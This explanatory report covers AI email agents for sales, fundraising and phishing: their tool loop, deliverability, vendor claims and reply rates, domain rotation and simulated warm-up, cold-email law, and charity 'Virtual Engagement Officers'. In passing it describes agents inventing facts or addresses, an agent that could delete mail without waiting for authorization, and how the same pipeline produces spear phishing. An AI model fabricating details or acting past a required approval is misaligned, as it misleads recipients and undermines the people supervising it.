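# AI email agents for sales outreach, fundraising and phishing

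## What an AI email agent is and how its messages reach an inbox

An AI email agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up recipients, email them and answer their replies in order to achieve a goal someone has set. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, only takes in and produces text, so it needs the tools to do everything else. Companies use such agents to find customers, charities and political campaigns can use them to ask for money, and criminals can use them to defraud people. People already use related tools for routine business correspondence. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) gives the Gemini assistant in Gmail and the autonomous agent OpenClaw as examples. It also cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms, in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email.

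### How a language model comes to send mail

A language model cannot open a mailbox on its own. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) divides an email agent into a model that picks the next action, ordinary software around that model, and an email service that holds and sends the messages. The software gives the model a list of tools for tasks such as searching the mailbox, creating a draft or sending a message. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details it requires, such as an address, a subject line and the message text. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then picks the next action. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

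An email agent can have just a few tools. The one in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) had five, which let it list, read, delete and send emails and search contacts by name. An agent for outreach usually also needs web search and a customer database.

Mail merge, which word processors have offered since about 1980, also writes to many people at once. It fills the gaps in a form letter from a spreadsheet, so everyone gets the same letter with a different name at the top. It cannot detect that a recipient has changed jobs, and it does nothing when somebody replies. A person who asks a chatbot for one draft gets new text, but still has to find the recipient, check the wording, paste it into a mail program and press send. An agent does these tasks itself, so the person loses the chances to notice a mistake that they might have had along the way.

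### One invitation from start to finish

Suppose a town library sets up an agent to invite 200 people to a free lecture on the history of the local river.

The work starts with the prompt, the written instructions that give the model its role, goal and limits. In its prompt, the library might tell the agent that it writes for the events office to fill seats, that the lecture starts at seven on 12 March, and that it may send one reminder but must not contact anyone again after they decline. If the prompt doesn't cover wheelchair access and a recipient asks about it, the agent may make something up unless it has a rule for questions it cannot answer.

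The agent then needs a recipient list. The library may supply the names of people who signed up for news of its events, or leave the agent to collect names from the websites of schools and history societies. Only the people who signed up have agreed to hear from the library.

For each name, the agent searches the web and the library's own records. A sales agent similarly searches a customer database, which holds earlier contacts and conversations with each person or company. *Beyond automation*, a guide from IBM, which sells such tools, describes agents that use this data to decide whom to contact, when, and how to tailor the message. At this stage, the agent can confuse people who share a name. For example, the library's list has a Maria Keller who taught geography at the town school, but the search finds a Maria Keller who builds bridges in another city, and the agent combines their details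 in its notes.

The model writes the message from the prompt and the notes. It might open with a line about Keller's years of teaching children how rivers work, which is a good reason to invite her. If the search was faulty, it might also congratulate her on a bridge she had nothing to do with. Even when the search results are correct, language models can make up a plausible detail, such as a book Keller never wrote, and the sentence will read as smoothly as a true one.

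If the list has no email address for someone, the agent may look for one, or the model may make up a plausible one. The invented address may belong to nobody, or to a different M. Keller, who then receives an invitation containing details of someone else's life. Either way, the agent sends the message from the mail account that the library connected, under the library's name.

Keller writes back that she would like to come and asks whether she can bring her sister. The agent reads her reply, checks for a free seat and answers, whereas a reply to a mail merge would wait for someone in the events office. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) breaks a similar job into steps: the assistant reads the email to find out what the sender wants to know, searches the user's recent mail for it, and sends the result as a reply. An agent can also follow up when nobody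 replies. IBM gives the example of a sales agent that tries a different angle and continues until the prospect responds or becomes a lower priority.

All of this depends on a stored record, because a model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the software supplies it again. The record has to show that Keller has accepted, that two seats are gone, and that her neighbour asked the library not to write again. If that last note is lost, the agent sends the neighbour a reminder. Such losses are a known problem. Software often condenses a long history to save space, and *Lost in Context Compaction* is about how side conditions of a task get lost in the process.

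An agent's tool calls can all succeed and the task still fail, because a call can fetch the wrong record and a mail program will report "sent" even when the message went to the wrong Maria Keller. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a test from Microsoft, gave eight model configurations 206 office tasks in a synthetic mailbox with a calendar and contacts. Each had 46 tools and up to 15 rounds per task. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 99.7% of its tool calls without an observed failure but passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although half marks were enough for a pass if no critical check failed. It did well on message-writing tasks (73%) and badly on those that required it to coordinate several operations (18%). The gap between successful calls and finished tasks is more useful than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to what agents manage today because newer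 models have since replaced all eight, each ran only once, and some tasks called for tools or mailboxes that the test did not provide.

### How much a person still decides

A person can approve or stop a message at almost any of these steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, has adopted these five levels.

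| Level | Role of the user | In the library's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A librarian runs the mailing and calls on the agent for a search or a sentence |
| 2 | Collaborator | Librarian and agent divide the work, and the librarian can edit or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks the librarian whom to favour and what tone suits |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and stops only when stuck or when an action needs a go-ahead |
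| 5 | Observer | The agent runs alone, while the librarian can read its log and switch it off |

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) gives a mundane example of an approval step. It prints the log of an agent that generates an email about an event, then pauses to ask the person who started the job for approval. The person sends the draft back with an instruction to change the date to October 31, and the agent rewrites it. The log also shows a language model judging whether the condition for pausing ("after email is generated") has been met, which is slightly unsettling.

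A software check that blocks an action is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. In the inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*, the user told the agent to wait for authorization before deleting anything, but the delete tool worked without authorization, so the mail was safe only as long as the model followed the instruction. A tool for sending email can have the same weakness.

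Even a firm stop works only if somebody is paying attention. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of users who lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever appears. A librarian who has read forty good invitations will probably skim the forty-first, which may be the one about the bridge.

### From the sending server to the inbox

Once the agent sends a message, it travels like any other email. NIST's *Trustworthy Email*, a 2019 guide from the US standards agency, describes the route. The agent's software, like an ordinary mail program, passes the message to a sending server. That server looks up the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to find the server that accepts mail for it. Using a protocol called SMTP, the sending server gives a return address and a recipient and transmits the message, and the receiving server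 replies with codes. SMTP lets a sender put any address in the "From" line that the reader sees, so receivers also check where a message came from (sender authentication).

The codes show what happens to the invitation sent to the invented address. M3AAWG (2026), the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, explains them in its guide for senders. The group's members include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Yahoo, according to Spam Resource (2025), a site about email. A code beginning with 2 means the server has accepted the message, 4 means the sender should try again later, and 5 means the sender should stop trying. The most common reason for a 5 is "user unknown", which is why the invitation to a nonexistent address is rejected. One such failure does little harm, but a large number suggests an old or badly kept list, and receivers lower their rating of the sender.

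After a server accepts a message, the receiving side still decides whether to deliver it to the inbox, send it to the spam folder or refuse it, based on the sender's identity and reputation and the message's content. NIST recommends running checks that need less computation first, so a receiver typically compares the sender with lists of known good and bad senders, then tests whether the message came from the domain it names, and finally examines words, links and attachments. The domain and the sending server's numerical address each have a reputation. A domain with no history gets extra scrutiny, especially if it suddenly sends a lot of email.

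Recipients add to this record whenever they press the spam button. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, senders to personal Gmail accounts must keep their Google-reported spam rate below 0.3%, and frequent complaints make later mail from the same domain more likely to land in the spam folder. The industry calls a sender's chance of reaching the inbox deliverability. If the library sent a batch of odd lecture invitations in March, its notices about overdue books could land in spam folders in April.

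### Spam, cold email and phishing

NIST describes unsolicited bulk email as "often in the eye of the beholder", because some senders see it as cheap marketing and many recipients see it as a scourge. Spamhaus, whose blocklists help mail providers refuse unwanted mail, applies a stricter test. It counts a message as spam if the recipient gave no verifiable permission for it and it belongs to a larger batch with "substantively identical content". The message's subject and honesty don't matter, so the definition can cover a truthful charity appeal but excludes a fraudulent letter sent to a single victim.

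Agents make the word "identical" harder to apply. If each of the library's 200 invitations mentions something different about its reader, it is unclear whether they still form a batch. Spamhaus also has a technical version of the test, which a message meets if the recipient's identity and context are irrelevant because it would suit many other people equally well. An invitation based on Keller's years of teaching geography arguably doesn't meet that test, but 200 rewordings of one sales pitch do. Spamhaus reports that senders already use language models to produce such rewordings.

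A cold email is an unsolicited message to someone who has had no earlier contact with the sender. Spamhaus accepts that one person may legitimately write to a stranger, but objects when the practice is automated and done in bulk. M3AAWG, an industry group that includes the largest mailbox providers, takes a harder line. Its November 2025 position concentrated on deceptive cold email, which imitates a personal message, but its 2026 guide for senders describes cold email as abusive without that qualification. IBM lists cold email among the normal output of a sales agent, so the M3AAWG guide treats a basic function of these products as abuse.

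A phishing message is disguised as a trustworthy one to get a click, a password, data or money from the recipient. In generic phishing, every recipient gets the same text, often with a greeting such as "Dear Customer". A spear phishing message is written for one recipient using facts about that person, and may mention a payroll discrepancy or a legal matter at their workplace. In business email compromise, the sender poses as a colleague, an executive or a supplier to get a payment or data. The message may contain no link, since a request to pay an invoice into a new bank account is enough.

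Studies of persuasion by email often report a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a message. The figure depends on who counts as a recipient. If someone sends 1,000 messages, 800 arrive and 40 people click, the click rate is 4% of messages sent or 5% of messages delivered. Some clicks may come from security software that opens links to inspect them. M3AAWG tells senders to treat large spikes in opens and clicks as a possible sign of this. A click alone does not usually cause a loss, because the victim still has to type in a password or approve a payment.

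### What separates honest outreach from fraud

Very little in the library's agent is specific to lectures. A fraudster also needs a goal, a list of names, some facts about each person, a convincing text, an account to send from and a way to answer replies. With a different goal and a false signature, the same steps produce spear phishing, and the sending tool works identically. The two uses differ in truthfulness, consent and purpose. The library gives its real name, and the lecture exists. Some of its recipients asked for such news, and any of them can opt out. If Keller accepts, she gets the evening she was promised, whereas a fraudster gains only if she misunderstands what she is agreeing to. An email can be acceptable in one of these respects but not in another. A cold sales email can be accurate but unwelcome, and the invitation that praises Keller's bridge has an honest purpose but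 contains a false sentence.

Four views of these agents are common. The most hopeful is that they extend honest work, so that a library with two employees can write 200 considered letters and answer every reply. A second view is that they will flood people with unwanted and false mail even when nobody means harm, because another message costs the sender almost nothing but takes up the reader's attention. Those most worried about crime argue that targeted fraud now takes little effort, because agents can automatically research thousands of victims, where a criminal could once research only a well-chosen few. Sceptics reply that the agents mostly improve the wording of old kinds of fraud, which good security already stops however well the message is written.

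## Sales agents: what is advertised and what is delivered

Many companies that sell to other businesses employ junior salespeople to find potential customers, write to them and arrange meetings for a senior colleague. Their usual title is sales development representative (SDR) or business development representative (BDR), so the industry calls an AI sales agent an "AI SDR" or "AI BDR".

### The sellers' case

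Companies that sell AI sales agents argue that sales outreach is a miserable job and that small firms cannot afford to hire anyone to do it. Carmichael-Jack (2026), whose company Artisan sells an agent named Ava, puts the average stay in such a job at about 14 months in *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*. He describes the work as sending slightly altered copies of one message hundreds of times a week and mostly getting no answer. Artisan's *You run the business* tells small firms that with Ava, owners need not choose between running a business and growing it. For example, two people who repair commercial ovens could write to every restaurant within fifty miles, but looking them all up would take weeks.

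The sellers also argue that a relevant message helps the person who gets it. A restaurant that has just opened a second kitchen may be glad to hear from an oven repairer. 11x's *Alice overview* describes an agent that watches for events such as new funding, hiring and job changes, and uses them to choose whom to contact. If agents did this well, each sender would bother fewer people who have no use for the offer. But a sender can use the same research to personalize a message to someone who is unlikely to buy.

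11x and Artisan have softened their claims about replacing staff. In a 2024 press release, 11x promised that each of its "digital workers" would "replace the work of 11 full-time employees". Its documentation now says that the digital workers do not replace human salespeople, who still hold the sales conversation and are responsible for the deal. Artisan became known for billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans", but Carmichael-Jack now writes that sales teams grow after they adopt Ava.

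### What five products offer

Alice has been in use since October 2023, according to AI Agent Index's *Alice*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents. The table compares it with Ava and three other products, mostly using the companies' own descriptions. Details of the other three come from Salesforge's *#1 AI SDR Built By Former VP Sales To Forge More Pipeline*, Instantly's *AI BDR limitations*, Instantly's *Best AI sales agents in 2026* and Smartlead's *AI SDRs Compared in 2026* (2026). Ava's $600 price comes from *Artisan Pricing* by 11x, a competitor.

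| Function | 11x's Alice | Artisan's Ava | Salesforge's Agent Frank | Instantly's agents | Smartlead's SmartAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contacts | Events such as a new job or funding | Over 250 million business contacts | Over 500 million contacts | Over 450 million contacts | Over 300 million profiles |
| Research | Public, social and live web data | At least 22 data sources | Websites, blogs, LinkedIn posts | Hiring, funding, product launches | Hiring, funding, new executives |
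| Writing | Separate text for each person, 105 languages | Separate text for each person, continual testing | Nine tones, over 20 languages | Drafts and tests of variants | Improves the series of emails |
| Sending | Sets up and replaces domains | Sends for each salesperson, with limits per mailbox | Unlimited mailboxes | Unlimited mailboxes | Dedicated servers |
| Replies | Sorts, drafts, passes on hard cases | Answers questions and objections | Continues towards a set goal | Answers within five minutes | Manages replies in one inbox |
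| Human approval | People check a sample | Optional at every stage | Optional | Optional | Advised for drafts |
| Price | On request | $600 a month, or custom | From $499 a month | Subscription after a free trial | From $39 a month, contact data extra |

Alice and Ava book meetings directly into a salesperson's calendar. Agent Frank sends a calendar link or asks for one, and Instantly can alert a salesperson when somebody wants to meet. The size of a contact database is a poor measure of its quality. Artisan's page for small firms advertises more than 350 million business contacts, 100 million more than Carmichael-Jack announced. SaaStr, which runs events for software businesses and uses Ava, reports that Artisan deleted 178 million records because they were poor.

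The advertised monthly price also leaves out some costs. Salesforge charges separately for domains and mailboxes, and Smartlead estimates that a fully autonomous agent costs $35,000 to $65,000 a year once data, sending infrastructure and supervision are included. Smartlead calls the pitch of a $500-a-month autonomous agent "mostly marketing". It sells a competing product, but it also carries email for hundreds of other companies' agents and can see where that email ends up.

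Customers decide how closely to supervise the agents. Agent Frank asks a person to review each message in Co-Pilot mode and sends messages without asking in Auto-Pilot mode. 11x contrasts Alice with an ordinary tool, whose user checks the output before it is sent. Alice's users review results and a sample of the messages, which makes them observers on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues. Artisan reports that over 90% of its customers run Ava fully autonomously. If that is right, most customers don't use the approval steps that the advertising emphasizes.

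Answering replies without supervision is probably the riskiest of these functions. Instantly gives the example of a prospect who writes "Great product, but we don't have budget right now". The software may classify this as interest and keep pushing for a meeting. It may also classify "Thanks for following up again", sent in the fourth round of emails, as neutral when the prospect may be irritated. In a long correspondence, it may repeat a question that the prospect answered two weeks earlier. Instantly sells the feature it recommends, which is having a person approve delicate replies, but the mistakes it describes are easy to recognise.

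### What the reply rates show

The most detailed published test is *How an AI Sales Agent Can Supercharge Cold Outreach by 30%* (2026), Snov.io's case study of its own agent. The company used the agent to define three types of customer, find 1,000 contacts for each, and send 3,000 emails. The reply rate was 7.1% in the best group and 3.2% and 4.3% in the other two. About 75 people, or 2.5% of all recipients, replied positively. Snov.io reports that the average reply rate was 30% higher than in an earlier campaign without AI.

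That comparison cannot show that the agent caused the increase. The two campaigns ran at different times, and the case study does not establish that they had the same audience or offer. The same agent wrote to every group in the new campaign, but the best group replied more than twice as often as the worst, so the choice of audience could easily account for a 30% difference. People also helped with the product description, chose one of four drafts for each group and adjusted the result. The campaign therefore seems to have tested three edited drafts, each sent to 1,000 people, which is closer to a good mail merge than to an agent that researches every recipient.

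A fair test would randomly split one list between the agent and a person or plain template, then count sales as well as replies. Vendors' figures usually lack such a control group. 11x reports that its customers get on average 30% more meetings per salesperson and pay half as much per lead, but gives neither the baselines nor the sample size. Instantly advertises a fourfold increase in reply rates. One customer quoted in 11x's *For frontier revenue teams* reports a 9.7% reply rate "across thousands of emails" and calls it nearly double the industry average.

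That average is uncertain. Instantly reports an average reply rate of 3.43% on its platform and 10.7% for the top tenth of senders. Smartlead cites the same 3.43% as an industry average and credits it to Hunter.io, another email company. Counting methods also differ. Artisan advises senders to leave out undelivered emails and to count each person once, however many emails they receive. If ten people each get three emails and one person answers, the rate is 10% of people but 3.3% of emails. A "reply" may also be a refusal, so the rate of positive replies is more informative.

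| Sender | Volume | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Snov.io, with its own agent | 3,000 emails | 2.5% positive |
| SaaStr, with Artisan's Ava | 6,892 emails in about six weeks | 3.6% positive |
| hpy, with Artisan's Ava | Two months | 2.8% positive, over 80 replies |
| Bioaccess, with Artisan's Ava | Not stated | 1.2% positive |
| Zirtual, with Artisan's Ava | 81,785 emails in three months | 27 positive replies a month |

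Zirtual received 27 positive replies a month for three months, or 81 in total, which is about one for every 1,000 emails. If each person received three emails, about 0.3% of them replied positively. Artisan presents this as a threefold improvement on Zirtual's previous tool, and it may well be one. SaaStr did far better, but many people in its market already know it, and the groups it wrote to included past attendees. SaaStr also published its own favourable account of the product. Artisan's site presents all these companies as successes, so customers who got no results are unlikely to be in the table.

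SaaStr's account does include one bad start, at the meal company CookUnity. It had two months of results that Carmichael-Jack himself called terrible, then changed its messages and audience until a meeting cost less than $50. He estimates that about one customer in ten never finds a cold email campaign that works. SaaStr also describes a campaign he ran to founders in San Francisco. He coached the agent to write in lower case with a few exclamation marks so that the emails would seem human, and the campaign got a 4% response. M3AAWG objects to this kind of imitation in its 2025 position on deceptive cold email.

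More human supervision may help, though the evidence is thin. Smartlead, citing "industry data", gives reply rates of 8 to 15% for campaigns that combine AI with people and 1 to 3% for fully autonomous ones. But it warns in the same article that audience, timing and sender reputation vary too much for a single comparison to be meaningful. Firms that keep people involved may also get more replies because they have better lists and more valuable products.

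### Customers who left

Cancelled contracts are a useful check on advertised results, because a customer who has paid for several months knows how many meetings the agent booked. *When AI SDR Claims Don't Hold Up*, by the software company Salesmotion, summarizes TechCrunch's March 2025 investigation of 11x, another software company. Former employees told TechCrunch that 70 to 80% of 11x's customers left. According to the summary, TechCrunch also reported that 11x had listed ZoomInfo and Airtable as customers when they were not. 11x replied that human error had left their logos on its website.

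The investigation also questioned how 11x counted its revenue, which allegedly included the full year of a contract even when the customer used a clause to leave after three months. 11x answered that it reported contracted revenue and that its investors knew this. It conceded that many of its earliest customers had left but said that retention had since risen to 79%. OnlyCFO, in *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, called that figure neither terrible nor great for a new kind of product, and pointed out that losing customers is not fraud, though misrepresenting those losses might be. The dispute concerns 11x in early 2025 and is little evidence of how well Alice works now.

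Artisan has too few public reviews to support firm conclusions. G2's *Artisan Sales Reviews* shows an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 from 15 reviews, including one titled "Promising idea, poor execution".

### Why a low reply rate still pays

A campaign that almost everyone ignores can still be profitable. Suppose the two oven repairers buy Artisan's $600 plan. Warmly, a competitor of Artisan, reports that the plan includes 30,000 credits and that a full campaign uses about 22 for each person contacted. The firm can therefore write to about 1,360 restaurants a month at 44 cents each. 11x reports that Artisan itself estimates 4 to 30 positive replies a month on this plan. If ten restaurants show interest and two of them sign contracts worth $2,000 each to the firm before the cost of the agent, the firm earns $4,000, or $3,400 after paying for the plan.

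On these figures an interested reply is worth $400 on average, so writing to another restaurant pays if the chance of interest is better than about 1 in 900. If one of the repairers spent ten minutes writing to each restaurant by hand, at $30 an hour, each message would cost $5 and the chance would have to be better than 1 in 80. A person therefore has good reason to skip unlikely restaurants that a firm with an agent mostly has no reason to skip. SaaStr reports that Artisan's simplest series of three emails costs about 20 cents a person. At that price, a 1 in 2,000 chance of interest is enough to break even.

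The firm's accounts leave out the time lost by the other 1,350 restaurants. If each restaurant gets three emails and spends five seconds per email, together they lose more than five and a half hours a month. That may be a fair exchange when ten restaurants want their ovens repaired. But the firm has reason to keep adding restaurants that are less likely to want a repair, until the last ones it contacts bring in only just enough money to cover the cost of emailing them, and those restaurants lose as much time as the first. At five seconds an email, the 81,785 emails in Zirtual's campaign would have taken recipients about 114 hours, or 84 minutes for each positive reply. The true figure is lower if many emails went unseen to spam folders.

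The products' terms also encourage volume. Salesforge recommends Agent Frank to firms that target at least 3,000 businesses and whose contracts are worth $5,000 to $100,000 a year, which leaves out many of the smallest firms. Its basic plan reaches 2,000 to 2,500 new people a month with 6,000 to 7,500 emails. At that rate, a firm with 3,000 possible customers will have emailed them all in under two months and must then stop, start again or widen its list.

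When many firms use sales agents, each makes it harder for the others to get attention. *Dear Sir or Madam, please ignore the nine emails* (Gupta, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of sellers and sales leaders said AI had improved their results. Yet a first meeting now takes 6 to 10 attempts at contact, up from 1 to 5 in 2018. AI may not be the cause, since buyers' habits have changed in other ways since 2018. But crowded inboxes would produce this pattern, in which sellers who use an agent do better than those who don't, and all of them have to send more.

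### Many domains and artificial warm-up

Higher volume does hurt senders in one way, because it brings more spam complaints, which damage a domain's reputation. Senders limit this damage by spreading mail over many domains and mailboxes. Each mailbox sends a modest amount, and if one domain loses its reputation, the others continue to work. The company keeps its address for invoices and ordinary letters separate. 11x's *Mailbox health and deliverability* explains that 11x replaces a domain with a new one when its health declines. Instantly does something similar with its sending servers' IP addresses on its plan for the largest senders.

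Many companies legitimately use several domains, such as one for receipts and another for newsletters. Mail providers object when the purpose is to escape a bad record. A reputation system works only if senders whose mail people dislike have trouble sending more of it. Replacement domains let those senders carry on, and recipients have to complain again.

Email providers are wary of new domains, so senders "warm up" each one first, which 11x's *How to warm up a new sending domain* describes as gradually increasing the volume. Starting with a few people who want the mail is uncontroversial, but there is a dispute over services that simulate wanted mail by exchanging messages among mailboxes that they control or that their customers have connected. The mailboxes open and answer these messages automatically. Instantly advertises a warm-up network of more than 4.2 million accounts.

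Mail providers use opens and replies to judge how real people react to a sender, so the ones that warm-up services simulate are forged evidence. *Safely warm up your sending domain*, from the email company Customer.io, says that providers detect the simulated activity and give no credit for it, and advises anyone who has used such a service to start again from scratch. Smartlead reports that agents' mail from poorly warmed mailboxes on shared servers goes to spam three to four times as often as mail from well-warmed mailboxes on dedicated servers. This does not refute Customer.io's claim, because the two groups differ in both servers and warm-up, and Smartlead sells both.

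### LinkedIn's response

The agents also depend on other companies' data, especially from LinkedIn, where people publish their employer and job title. In March 2025 the company pages of Apollo.io and Seamless.ai disappeared from LinkedIn. MarTech's *Are more lead gen providers disappearing from LinkedIn?* reported that both firms offered browser extensions that salespeople used to take data from the site. Their products continued to work. LeadGenius' *LinkedIn's B2B Data Crackdown* found that Apollo's page was back by July 2026 and cautioned that a page's absence does not show the reason for it. LinkedIn also sued the data company Proxycurl in January 2025 and announced a resolution that July.

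LinkedIn temporarily banned Artisan in December 2025. It objected to the use of its name on Artisan's website and to data brokers that had scraped LinkedIn, and it reinstated the company after two weeks of negotiations and changes. LinkedIn is also trying to keep automated writing off its own pages. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts at automated comments within a few months. At the same time, LinkedIn was removing its own tool for rewriting users' posts.

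### The law on commercial cold email

Rules on unsolicited email differ so much between countries that the same campaign can be lawful in Ohio and unlawful in Germany. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business email strangers without asking first, and it covers email between companies as well as email to consumers. The sender must give a truthful name and subject line, make clear that the message is an advertisement, include a postal address, offer a way to opt out, and honour opt-outs within ten business days. Each email that violates the Act can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. The Federal Trade Commission, other public authorities and internet service providers can bring cases under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

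The Act therefore leaves recipients to opt out of each sender separately. Some of its provisions are particularly relevant to agents. A sender whose message already breaks the main rules commits a further violation if they collected the address automatically from a website that forbids this, or generated it from combinations of names and letters.

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email, except that it may write to existing customers about similar products if they can easily refuse. Member states decide how far to protect companies that receive marketing email. Germany generally requires consent for business recipients too, whereas France allows an email related to the recipient's job if the person has been told and can object. A work address that contains a person's name is also personal data under the General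 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the sender needs a legal basis for using it, must explain where the data came from, and must stop when the person objects.

Artisan advertises that Ava automatically provides the GDPR notice and an unsubscribe link. Both meet legal duties, but neither supplies the consent that the ePrivacy rules often require. "GDPR-ready" therefore does not mean that a customer may email anyone in Europe, and treating it as permission to do so could be expensive.

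The United Kingdom's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations require consent for marketing email to individuals, including sole traders and some partnerships, with a similar exception for existing customers. Limited companies may get cold email without consent if the sender identifies itself and gives an address for opting out. This distinction may be hard to apply automatically. Ava's database includes 130 million local businesses, and a self-employed plumber can look much like a plumbing company on a map.

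Under these laws, a business that buys an agent remains responsible for the emails that advertise its products, including any it never read. The British rules apply to whoever transmits a message or instigates it, and the American Act covers a company that pays another to send on its behalf. None of these laws treats the software as the sender. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise held the airline responsible for false information from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

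The agent's vendor may also be liable. CAN-SPAM exempts companies that only carry a message automatically, provided somebody else chose the recipients or supplied their addresses. An ordinary mail service easily qualifies. 11x tells customers that "Alice decides who to contact and what to say", and a vendor that promises this would have trouble arguing that it only carried the messages.

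## Fundraising agents for charities and political campaigns

Sales agents mostly write to strangers, but a charity's agent usually writes to past donors or, if the charity is a university, to its alumni. Many recipients therefore know the sender, and some are glad to hear from it.

### Donors without a gift officer

Large charities and universities employ gift officers, who get to know individual donors and ask them for money. Most organisations have so few gift officers that they can actively manage only 2 to 3% of their donors, according to The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions*. Adam Martel, whose company Givzey sells a fundraising agent, put the figure at 10 to 20% in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That’s Already Raising Money* (2024). The other donors get newsletters and mass appeals. At William & Mary, a university in Virginia, more than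 30,000 people gave in one year, but staff had meaningful contact with only 10,000 of them. Matthew Lambert, who runs its fundraising, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) that he had 40 jobs he could not fill.

Charities have a better argument for using an agent than most sales firms do. Someone who gives $50 a year will never give enough to cover much of a gift officer's time, so the agent does work that nobody would otherwise do. Martel reports that donors often reply that they haven't heard from the organisation in 15 or 20 years. They almost certainly have, but only through mass mail.

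### How a Virtual Engagement Officer works

Givzey, which also trades as Version2.ai, calls its agent a Virtual Engagement Officer (VEO). Each VEO handles about 1,000 donors by email, text message and recorded videos of a lifelike avatar, and can have a robot write notes in ink. It works from material the institution has approved, such as its website and marketing documents. It doesn't search the web for facts about donors, which removes one way of confusing two people with the same name. If the institution connects its donor database, the VEO can also mention a donor's earlier gifts. The most common early mistakes involved names, such as a letter to one spouse when the couple had asked for letters to both.

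Besides asking for money, the VEO sends birthday greetings, invites people to events and answers their questions throughout the year. When William & Mary gained the top US classification for research universities, its VEO told its donors without being instructed to. Several wrote back to ask what the status meant and how the university would keep it, and the VEO answered with examples of current projects. In early tests, a VEO also offered to introduce graduates to the careers office when they indicated on LinkedIn that they were looking for work. Some accepted, though others might find it unsettling that their old college had noticed their LinkedIn status.

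Supervision loosened quickly. In 2024, fundraisers at the pilot institutions still checked messages before they went out. A year later, Susan Lewers, who supervises a VEO at the Illinois Institute of Technology, let it send messages without her approval. She had "a moment of panic" when it texted everyone on its list a video she had not seen, though the video was fine. She compared not approving its messages to not reading her gift officers' emails. But a gift officer who misremembers a fact will probably repeat it to only a few people, while a VEO can send an error to 1,000 donors in an afternoon.

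GiveCampus markets a competing product on how closely people can supervise it. Its *Agentic AI Fundraising Doesn’t Mean All or Nothing Control* (2026) describes an agent with three settings. In the first, a person approves every message; in the second, a person reviews a sample; and in the third, the agent writes, sends and replies alone. The institution can also require the agent to stop and bring in a person when a donor replies angrily or gives far more than last time. These stops are sensible because a prepared answer is most likely to be wrong when a donor's reply is unusual.

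Institutions have generally been open about using AI. In the 2024 pilot, donors had to opt in, and Givzey told them clearly that the fundraiser was not a real person. Cleveland State University's *Meet Ava, CSU's First Fully Autonomous AI Advancement Team Member* (2025) introduces a VEO that shares its name with Artisan's sales agent. Still, a human name, a face and a note in ink suggest a person, and a donor who skims the messages could miss the disclosure.

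Donors also tell fundraisers private things. Dan Frezza of the College of Charleston said he had deliberately left some very personal details out of donors' files. The VEO recorded every exchange, and he did not yet know how to make it leave such details out.

### From $100 to $20 million

The table tracks the money VEOs have raised. All the figures originate with the company and were reported in its press release (Givzey, 2026), Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*, the Chronicle and The NonProfit Times.

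| Time | Total raised | Scale at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | $3,400 in a small test | 13 gifts, 119 donors |
| October 2024 | $100, the official first gift | College of Charleston |
| May 2025 | $1 million | 35,000 donors |
| July 2025 | $2 million | 50 institutions |
| Between July 2025 and March 2026 | Over $4 million | About 150 VEOs, more than 80,000 donors |
| March 2026 | Over $10 million | Largest single gift $100,000 |
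| Five months later | Over $20 million | 200 partner organisations |

Givzey does not count the summer test towards its first gift, perhaps because staff were still checking the messages.

The $4 million came from more than 25,000 gifts, an average of about $160. The typical gift was probably smaller, because a few large ones raise the average. The largest by then was $42,000. The total works out to about $50 for each donor on the VEOs' lists and $27,000 for each VEO. In 2024 Givzey hoped to charge $15,000 to $20,000 once it had enough customers. At that price, an average VEO would have brought in more than it cost, but not by a wide margin.

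Results varied a lot between institutions. Bucknell University alone raised over $250,000, about an eighth of the $2 million that 50 institutions had raised by July 2025. Martel says this is because Bucknell "put great donors in the portfolio". William & Mary cautiously assigned people who had never given, or who seemed unlikely to give much, to its VEO. Lambert now thinks it would have raised more with better prospects.

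### What donors would have given anyway

Good prospects may well give without the VEO, but the totals count every gift that arrives through one, including gifts that a printed appeal would have brought in. Martel himself reports that VEOs are replacing a lot of direct mail. Before the pilot began, Frezza rightly asked how the results would compare with "what a normal world would have otherwise looked like".

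The company's other figures do not address his point. Pulse 2.0 reports that 43% of donors in contact with a VEO gave more than in the previous year. But in any year some donors increase their gifts regardless of who writes to them, and if the count includes lapsed donors, any gift from someone who gave nothing the year before would count as an increase. The advertised opt-out rate of 0.1% is also hard to interpret, because donors can ignore the messages without opting out.

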